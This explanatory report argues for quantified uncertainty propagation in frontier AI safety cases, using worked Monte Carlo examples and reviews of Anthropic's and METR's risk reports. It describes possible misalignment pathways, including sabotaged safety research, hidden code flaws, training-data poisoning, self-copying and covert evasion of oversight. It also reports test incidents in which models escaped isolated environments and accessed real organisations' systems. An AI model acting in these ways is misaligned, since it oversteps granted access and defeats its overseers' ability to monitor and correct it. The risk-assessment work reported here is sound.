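# Requiring quantified uncertainty propagation in frontier AI safety cases

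## What does it mean to propagate uncertainty in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear, aviation and defence industries have relied on safety cases for decades, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) now publish similar documents. The arguments in these documents depend on quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as how much an AI model would help a criminal or how often its safeguards fail.

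Propagating uncertainty means calculating how uncertain a safety case's result is, given the uncertainty in its inputs and in the risk model that combines them. The risk model is the calculation or chain of reasoning that leads from the inputs to an estimate of harm, not the AI model being assessed. Most developers instead state their conclusion as a word such as "low" or as a single figure. The proposal would require them to propagate the uncertainty through to that conclusion.

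### Origins and parts of a safety case

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965. Until then, assurance in fields like energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following design rules for a product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that design rules did not push firms to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The argument has to concern outcomes, so showing that the firm followed a standard or ran the latest tests is not enough.

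Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a cyberattack example, adapted from an earlier template, in which the objective is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument splits this into the claims that the system would not "uplift" (meaningfully help) attackers who use conventional methods, even with no safeguards in place, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Evidence supports the claims, and in Buhl and colleagues' sketch it includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the system misbehave, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to its abilities. The scope states when the argument holds. Theirs allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software,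 after which the developer must write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They also acknowledge that some engineers believe safety cases create a false sense of assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that a firm writes to confirm a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases are moving in this direction. Traditional safety cases follow a system from design to decommissioning, while AI safety cases mostly argue, at the point of release, that testing found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one step in showing that it is safe. Safety cases are also harder to make for AI. *A Structured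 Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with the deterministic, specification-driven systems for which engineers first designed safety cases. Without a specification, it is harder to define a failure, and harder still to estimate how often one will occur.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes something close to a safety case. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can and tend to do, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it. In the August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) has a core argument, eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and an overall assessment. The claims are graded in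 words, and one is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, observes that the report treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally.

Review of these reports is looser than a nuclear engineer would expect. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August misalignment section. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed publication.

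OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It offered some initial guidelines for safety cases for training frontier models, and was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines.

### One claim, stated three ways

Suppose a developer claims that its AI model gives attackers no meaningful help, and defines this as fewer than five extra successful cyberattacks a year on average. The figures that follow are invented. The risk model multiplies three inputs:

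- 500 attempted attacks a year by people who would turn to the AI model for help
- a rise of 2 percentage points in the chance that an attempt succeeds, if the AI model helps
- a 10% chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards and obtains that help

The product is one extra successful attack a year. This is a point estimate, a single figure with no range or distribution. It is well below five, so the claim seems to hold, but a reader cannot tell whether the estimate comes from good data or from three guesses.

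The developer might then admit that the 2-point rise came from a small trial and could be three times too high or too low. Replacing it with 0.67 points and then 6 points gives 0.33 and 3 extra attacks, respectively, so the claim still holds. This is deterministic sensitivity analysis, which means changing one or a few inputs by hand to see how much the result changes. But the other two inputs are still set to their best guesses, and the developer may know them no better than the first.

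Now suppose all three inputs vary together. The developer is 90% sure that the rise in success and the safeguard figure are each right to within a factor of three, and the number of attempts to within a factor of four. Assume also that the errors are independent and that each input follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can be wrong by a multiple. Monte Carlo simulation combines the three by drawing values at random many thousands of times. The middle result is still one extra attack a year, but the 90% range runs from about 0.1 to 8. The average is 2.2, because the high values lie much further from the middle result than the low ones do. The chance that the true figure is above five, which is the exceedance probability for that level, is about 10%.

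All three results come from the same risk model and best guesses, but only the last shows that, under the developer's own assumptions, the claim has a one-in-ten chance of being false.

### Doubt about inputs, doubt about the risk model, and chance

The example so far covers only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the input values of a model whose form is taken as given. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model itself, including its form, its assumptions and the scenarios it leaves out.

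The example multiplies by 10% to account for safeguards, which assumes that each attacker has to find a separate way around them. If somebody publishes a method that works for everyone, the safeguards stop almost nobody, and the best guess rises from one extra attack a year to ten. If the developer gives this scenario a one in ten chance, the exceedance probability rises from about 10% to about 17%. More careful ranges for the original inputs would not have shown this, because the weakness is structural and lies in how the risk model combines them.

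That adjustment was possible only because somebody had thought of the scenario and was willing to put a number on it. Scenarios nobody has thought of are much harder to include, and they are a large part of the worry about AI. Anthropic's August report covers them in the seventh of its eight claims, that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient". If that claim is wrong, the overall rating could be too low even if the verbal grades on the other claims are all right.

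Another distinction is between doubt about a fixed fact, called epistemic uncertainty, and random variation between events, called aleatory uncertainty. The average number of extra attacks a year is a fixed fact that the developer is unsure of, while the number in any particular year also depends on chance. Even if the developer knew that the average was exactly one, and attacks succeeded independently of each other, about 37% of years would see no extra attack and about 26% would see two or more. Better trials can reduce the doubt about the average but not the random variation from year to year.

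The two kinds of uncertainty also behave differently over time. Good and bad years roughly cancel over a decade, but an error in the estimated average adds up. If a developer releases a system because it estimates one extra attack a year, and the true average is eight, it should expect about eighty extra attacks in ten years instead of ten. When a risk report merges both kinds of uncertainty into one probability, readers can't tell which kind they are looking at. Some assurance methods keep track of both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, uses theories that propagate epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. One such theory links the probability that a system contains no faults, which expresses uncertainty about a fixed fact, to the system's reliability in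 use.

Most AI safety cases are written arguments and contain no formula like the one above. A claim in such a case can include a probability, and a reader can also be more or less confident in the argument for that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster who predicts sunshine has been wrong one time in twenty, the resulting 95% confidence describes the forecasting and its track record, and is separate from any probability in the forecast itself. A developer can therefore express its doubt in the claim or in its confidence in the argument. It can make a bold claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, with less confidence, or a weaker claim, such as that the probability of harm above a stated number of deaths is no more than some percentage, with more confidence. Two reports that look very different can therefore express much the same belief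 about the danger.

### Three strengths of obligation

"Requiring uncertainty analysis" can mean several things, which differ a good deal in how much they burden and constrain a developer.

The weakest obligation is for the developer to disclose what it is unsure of, with ranges where it can. It may then state its conclusion however it likes. In the example, it would publish the three ranges, mention the risk of a shared method for beating the safeguards, and still conclude that the AI model gives no meaningful help. Anthropic's August report already does part of this. It lists as limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may notice more often that they are being tested, than the company believes. Readers have to work out for themselves how much each limitation should change the final rating.

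A stronger obligation would require the developer to propagate uncertainty to the conclusion. The developer would have to report that there is a 17% chance of more than five extra attacks a year, and show how it calculated that figure. An outsider could then dispute a particular input and see how much it changes the result. The developer could still release the AI model whether the chance was 17% or 70%.

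The strongest version is propagation with a decision rule. Before seeing the results, the developer or a regulator sets a risk threshold, above which the AI model may not be trained, used or released, and decides how sure the developer must be that the risk is below it. If the rule allowed release only when the chance of more than five attacks was under 5%, the AI model in the example would fail, with or without the structural adjustment.

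Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective that could serve as the threshold in such a rule. It counts a risk as unacceptable if the AI system has a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A working rule would also need to specify which figure from an uncertain estimate to compare with the threshold. In the cyberattack example, counting parameter uncertainty alone, the middle estimate of 1 and the average of 2.2 are both below a limit of five, but the upper end of the 90% range, at 8, is above it. Unless the rule says which figure counts, the developer can choose one after seeing the results.

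Anthropic's policy contains no such numerical rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### The question in dispute

The central question is whether frontier AI developers should have to propagate uncertainty to their conclusions, and if so, whether a rule fixed in advance should then bind their decisions. Supporters of a requirement argue that outsiders have trouble checking a verbal rating. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, but readers cannot tell from the words alone how much the probability changed. METR's *Review of "Risks from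 automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support a rating of "very low". Sceptics reply that many of the inputs would be guesses, that a distribution built on guesses looks more scientific than it is, and that a firm with a product to release has a strong incentive to choose convenient guesses. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence in a safety case, but also found that trying to do so can improve the case. Governments have already imposed requirements of this type on drug companies, nuclear operators and banks, so there is a record of how such rules work in practice.

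## How do AI developers and current rules express risk and uncertainty?

In late 2026, frontier developers mostly describe the risk of catastrophe in words, and the rules that apply to them allow this. Anthropic comes closest to a risk model like the one in the cyberattack example. In the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report, it writes expected harm as a sum of products, but it grades the factors with words like "low" instead of numbers.

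### How Anthropic builds its misalignment rating

The report covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model called Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and, according to Axios, does not plan to release. Anthropic is concerned that a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. It lists eight ways this could happen, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning its successors' training data, copying itself to outside computers or undermining decisions in a government.

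Anthropic estimates expected catastrophic harm, which means the harm of each outcome weighted by its probability. It divides this into three parts:

- harm through the eight pathways, from misalignment that emerged on its own
- harm through pathways missing from the list, also from misalignment that emerged on its own
- harm from misalignment that a person or an AI model deliberately engineered

Anthropic analyses the eight listed pathways in the most detail. It separates misalignment it knows about from two kinds it might have missed: pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only with particular inputs. For each kind, expected harm is the product of three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do if nobody intervened, and how likely Anthropic is to fail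 to stop it.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nobody intervened | Chance that mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (Anthropic has seen examples) | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No grade | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low, combined with chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

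If the grades were numbers, a reader could multiply across each row and add up the results. Even without numbers, the table shows which grades matter most. The row for known misalignment depends on the harm being small and the safeguards working, because that misalignment does exist. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic gives no grade for the harm and claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" to work, so the argument depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist. But "very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, which would change the row's total by a factor of a hundred, while moving "somewhat low" from 20% to 40% would only double it.

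Words like "likely" also make it hard to check a chain of claims. Anthropic argues in four steps that it would probably prevent most kinds of reversible harm from known or context-dependent misalignment inside the company. A misaligned model would likely make several attempts, many of them would likely happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would likely notice at least one, and it would then likely prevent the harm. Each step assumes that the earlier ones hold, so the probabilities multiply. If "likely" means 80%, the chance that all four steps hold is only 41%, too low to conclude that harm is "likely to be mitigated". For an 80% conclusion, each step would need a probability of about 95%. Anthropic may well believe that each step is that probable, but "likely" could mean either 80% or 95%.

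### Several claims that rest on one premise

Claim 1 is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit harm. The claim is not a factor in the table, but many of the grades depend on it. Anthropic often argues that it looked for some kind of misalignment and didn't find it, which is good evidence only if models can't hide what they are doing.

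Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", is a good example. Anthropic gives four arguments for it and grades each one separately:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- The way Anthropic trained the current models makes it "somewhat unlikely".
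- The company's alignment tests make it "unlikely".

Four separate arguments can reasonably support a stronger conclusion than any one of them. In an invented example, a reader starts at 50%, and each argument alone would lower that to 20% for "unlikely" or 30% for "somewhat unlikely". If the arguments are independent, together they lower the probability to about 1%.

But the arguments are not fully independent. The argument from earlier models assumes Claim 1 outright, and the arguments from experiments and alignment tests also depend on misbehaviour being visible. Suppose there is a 15% chance that Claim 1 is false, and that if it is, only the argument from training still counts and the probability is 30%. The overall probability then rises from about 1% to about 5.5%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

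Anthropic grades covert capabilities as "unlikely" and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", so it is more confident in its conclusion than in one of the main premises. The grades can be consistent if pervasive misalignment would be improbable even in a model that could hide it. To check this, readers would need numbers, or at least a separate grade for the likelihood of pervasive misalignment in such a model.

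Anthropic has less evidence about pathways missing from its list. It supports Claim 7, that its threat modelling is sufficient, mainly by saying that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause harm, identified eight pathways, and has an argument for why each is unlikely or manageable. Whether the list is missing a pathway is a structural uncertainty, and failing to think of a ninth is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

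### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has used similar wording since. In February 2026, it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it concluded that the overall risk for Mythos Preview, a more capable model, was "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it graded the risk "low".

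The risk rose in April without changing the grade, then rose again in August and changed it. The April increase may still have been larger, because a grade changes only when the risk crosses a boundary. The August rating may also measure something slightly different, since Anthropic called the threat "sabotage" in its February report but used the heading "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August.

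Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and, on July 30, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

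Incidents like these could affect several parts of the risk model, because they could mean that known misalignment does more harm than Anthropic thought, that safeguards fail more often, or that models are better at evading oversight. In the August report, Anthropic connects the Hugging Face incident to one specific claim, and is less confident in its argument from deliberately misaligned models as a result. It also discloses that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident, which involved Mythos 5. The overall rating does not show how much the lower confidence or the unreviewed transcripts matter.

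According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. It had found an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The earlier rating was too low because nobody at the company had noticed the gap. A probability distribution would also have understated the risk if Anthropic's risk model had left out the possibility of an unnoticed failure. Including even a modest chance of such a failure would have raised the original estimate.

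### METR's reviews

METR published reviews of Anthropic's reports in May, October and November 2026. It agreed with the overall rating each time but had serious criticisms of the evidence or the reasoning.

The May review concerned Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D) was very low. METR (2026) objected most to a survey about how Anthropic used its models, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like this one. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

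METR also found a structural problem with Anthropic's argument that its models could not fully automate AI research. Even before AI can fully automate research, it could speed it up enough to be dangerous.

METR agreed with the rating, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key domain. If Anthropic had published a probability with a range, METR could also have said whether the range was too narrow or the estimate too low.

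METR's October review covered the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues said that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. They called their review "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

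In November METR returned to automated R&D, this time with much more access to Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D was at least partly numerical. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company was watching for "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the rate before AI sped up the work. Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, but said it was less confident in this assessment. One reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, was that the company's best tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

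In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to a companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), this was hard to judge partly because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

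An exceedance probability would be useful here. Anthropic thought it had probably not crossed the threshold, and METR thought it plausibly had. These statements could reflect a serious disagreement, such as 10% against 60%, or none at all if both had about 30% in mind. Both organisations could state a probability without good data. The probabilities would be judgements, but readers could see how far apart they were and compare them with later evidence.

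### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI mostly classifies what its models can do. It writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over AI. It is still working out how to assess harmful manipulation. The framework expresses these estimates, "where appropriate and practicable", as risk tiers that describe what a model could do or help somebody do.

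For cyberattacks, a Tier 2 model gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The tiers in the framework are verbal descriptions, although OpenAI says the system "seeks to quantify" capabilities. They also cover only part of the risk. A cyberattack tier would help to estimate how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would get past the safeguards.

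OpenAI handles uncertainty mainly through safety margins. It treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because it expects better prompting and supporting software to bring out abilities that the test missed. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

This cautious rule doesn't require a probability distribution. It may work better than a distribution when developers have very little data, because a developer that can't estimate a probability has to assume the worse case. How strict the rule is depends on what counts as ruling something out. In the cyberattack example, the chance of more than five extra attacks a year was 10% before the structural adjustment. One developer might consider that low enough to rule out more than five, while another might insist on 1%. OpenAI's framework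 describes the final decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

The framework also commits OpenAI to document why it considers a risk acceptable and to list reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This resembles a deterministic sensitivity analysis written in words. An outsider with the document could look for those conditions and challenge the decision if one occurred.

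In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and how to investigate misalignment incidents. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach for each stage from research to public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Both documents focus on what OpenAI does to reduce risk. A safety case also needs an estimate of the remaining risk, and uncertainty propagation would apply to that estimate.

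Google DeepMind also uses capability thresholds. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further precautions. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The levels are described in words, so the company, much like OpenAI, must decide how sure it needs to be that a model is still below one.

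### What the rules require

The main rules in Europe and the United States require developers to assess catastrophic risks and explain how they do it, but none requires them to propagate uncertainty to a numerical conclusion.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring quantified uncertainty propagation. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they also agree to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment and the safeguards, which goes further than disclosing that uncertainty. But developers can set the margin by judgement. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the Code, and that framework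 uses verbal tiers and holistic decisions.

OpenAI uses the same document to comply with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. This law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, but lets them choose their own methods. OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk to include any "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This definition quantifies the severity of the harm but not its probability, whereas the illustrative objective from Buhl and colleagues quantifies both. Without a limit on probability, a developer could calculate a full distribution but would have no threshold to compare it with.

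New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to California's. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but lets them choose how to estimate risk.

Of the three strengths of obligation, both state laws require disclosure. The EU Code adds a qualitative decision rule but does not require the developer to calculate how much risk it is accepting.

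Developers can commit to more than the law requires, but Anthropic has loosened its commitments. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both choices as necessary for flexibility. Developers have a reasonable case for flexibility when nobody knows how to measure these risks well, but flexibility also means that a developer need not act differently when its risk estimate worsens.

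### Are current claims precise enough to check?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can't yet verify what AI companies claim about safety. She says that claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions. Claims about alignment tests, for example, are hard to interpret because training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests.

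This supports requiring more precise conclusions. Precision makes the inputs and reasoning easier to check, although the final probability remains hard to verify because one year without a catastrophe is consistent with an annual risk of either 0.1% or 5%.

However, Cotra mainly recommends producing much more evidence, with less emphasis on verifying companies' current claims. She thinks that the science is at an early stage and that nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, in large part because AI systems might suddenly become much more capable by helping to improve themselves. If she is right, a developer that had to publish a distribution today would base much of it on judgement, and a distribution that honestly reflected the developer's uncertainty might be too wide to settle whether to release a model. That would still be useful to know, especially if the developer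 would otherwise have called the risk "low".

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. Companies could also learn from each other's methods. Risk reports already do some of this without numerical conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

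Commercial secrecy limits how far this can go, as Cotra acknowledges. For example, METR could freely share the highest-level conclusions about risk from its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A requirement to publish calculations would run into the same problem. Outsiders could check the arithmetic, but someone with access to the confidential evidence would have to check whether the inputs were reasonable.

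## How is uncertainty carried through a numerical risk model?

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008), which writes international guidance on measurement, divides the work of carrying uncertainty through a numerical model into formulation, propagation and summarizing. Monte Carlo simulation, which produced the range of results in the cyberattack example, is a way to do the propagation step. Nearly all the judgement goes into formulation, where the analyst chooses a formula, the distributions of the inputs and any correlations between them. These choices mathematically determine the distribution of the result and the rest is computation, so anyone who disputes the result has to dispute one of the choices.

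### Setting up the model

The example in this section is invented, including every number in it. A developer wants to know how often criminals would cause a catastrophe with the help of its AI model. It defines the result, R, as the average number of such events per year, and sets a risk threshold of 0.01, or one event per century. Its formula is R = A × B × C, where:

- A is the number of serious attempts per year, with a median of 10
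- B is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, with a median of 0.01
- C is the chance that an attempt succeeds once it is past the safeguards, with a median of 0.01

The true figure is equally likely to be above or below the median. The developer also has to say how far off each median could be. In this example, the developer sets the 95th percentile of each input at ten times the median, so it estimates a 5% chance of more than 100 attempts a year and a 5% chance that more than one in ten attempts gets past the safeguards.

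It then needs a shape for each distribution. As in the cyberattack example, it chooses the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that bell curve, σ, follows from the 95th percentile, which lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle:

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

The choice of a distribution's shape matters most where data are scarcest. *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recommends using the widest family of distributions consistent with what the analyst knows and testing whether other shapes would change the conclusion. The EPA also wants analysts to disclose when experts supplied a distribution, because readers could otherwise mistake opinion for hard data.

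A distribution can also allow impossible values. B and C are probabilities, but a lognormal distribution with these settings goes above 1 about once in 2,000 draws. Capping both at 1 would lower the average result only from 0.0189 to 0.0185, so the figures below are calculated without the cap unless stated otherwise. The cap has a much larger effect when the inputs are correlated.

### Running the simulation

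For each run, the computer draws three random numbers from a standard bell curve, one per input, and converts each into a value with the formula median × exp(1.40 × z), where z is the random number. For example, draws of 1, −0.5 and 0.3 give about 41 attempts a year, a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 1.5% chance of success after that, which multiply to about 0.003 events a year. The computer stores the result and repeats the process many thousands of times.

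The analyst then sorts the results and reads off the median, the 95th percentile and the exceedance probability for the threshold. If the three inputs are independent, the results are:

| Summary of R | Events per year |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.001 |
| Mean | 0.019 |
| 95th percentile | 0.054 |
| Chance that R is above 0.01 | 17% |

This example can be checked by hand. The product of independent lognormal inputs is also lognormal, and the variances of the logarithms add, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of R is 1.40 × √3, or about 2.42. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(2.42² / 2), or about 19 times the median. Most realistic models can't be solved this way, so analysts use simulation.

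The number of runs needed depends on which figure the analyst wants. With 10,000 runs, the exceedance probability in this example is typically accurate to within half a percentage point, but the mean is typically off by about 20%, because it depends heavily on a few extreme draws. A million runs would reduce that error to about 2%. EPA advises analysts to use more runs than they think necessary, repeat the simulation with different random numbers, and report whether the upper tail is stable. More runs reduce only the error from random sampling, not errors in the input distributions.

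Running time is rarely a good reason to skip uncertainty propagation. It takes a fraction of a second for a formula like this one. For slow models, *Probabilistic analysis and computationally expensive models* (Griffin, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) recommends options such as emulators, which are fast approximations of the full model.

EPA considers a simulation unnecessary if a screening calculation known to overstate the risk still puts it clearly below the level of concern. In the example, the developer could set all three inputs to their 95th percentiles, which gives one event a year. That is a hundred times the threshold, so the developer can't use this calculation to justify skipping the simulation.

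### Why the best guess is not the expected result

If the developer had multiplied its three medians, it would have reported 0.001 events a year, a tenth of the threshold. The mean calculated from the same beliefs is nearly twice the threshold.

As in the cyberattack example, the high values pull up the average. A rate ten times the median is 0.009 events a year above it, while a rate one tenth of the median is only 0.0009 below it. Here, the highest 5% of draws account for 78% of the mean.

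The developer could have found the right mean without a simulation by multiplying the means of the inputs instead of their medians. Each input's mean is 2.66 times its median, so the product is 26.6 × 0.0266 × 0.0266, or 0.019. But this works only when the model just multiplies or adds independent inputs. In other models, setting every input to its mean can give the wrong average. Wilson (2021), in *Methodological Note*, therefore argues that health economists should always report the average from a probabilistic analysis.

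A point estimate can get the mean right and still be badly wrong about the probability of an outcome that matters to a decision maker. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give an example about alien civilisations. They multiply nine factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star, and each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. If that chance were known exactly, the probability of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when they drew the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the midpoints are also the means.

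Safety cases have the same problem in reverse, since the developer wants to know how likely a bad outcome is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists Monte Carlo simulation among the types of evidence that can show whether a system meets a threshold. Under its assumptions, the developer in the example could truthfully say both that its AI model has an 83% chance of meeting the threshold and that the expected rate is almost double the threshold. The mean is relevant to the total harm to expect over many such decisions, while the exceedance probability is how likely this particular AI model is to be over the limit.

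### Setting the correlations

The results so far assume that the inputs are independent, meaning that if the developer has underestimated one, it is no more likely to have underestimated the others. That is often unrealistic. If an AI model is more capable than its developer thinks, it might be both easier to jailbreak and more useful to an attacker once jailbroken. Weak safeguards might also attract more attempts.

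Estimates of a risk model's inputs can also be correlated because they rely on the same evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this the "state-of-knowledge correlation" and asks analysts to account for it. If an analyst uses one dataset to estimate the failure rates of several similar parts, an error in the dataset shifts all the estimates in the same direction, even if the parts fail independently. NRC warns that ignoring this correlation makes the estimates of both the mean risk and its uncertainty too low. An AI developer that asks the same five experts for all three inputs would have the same problem, because a panel that is too optimistic about one input is probably too optimistic about the others.

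To include correlation, the computer draws the three random numbers so that they tend to be high or low together. If the correlation is perfect, it uses one random number for all three inputs.

| Correlation between each pair of inputs (in logarithms) | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that R is above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 29% |

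The point estimate doesn't change, but with perfect correlation the 95th percentile is almost twenty times higher than with independent inputs. The mean rises even more, to about 6.8 events a year, but most of that comes from draws in which a "probability" is above 1. With B and C capped at 1, the mean is about 2, so an analyst who didn't check for impossible values would have overstated it more than threefold.

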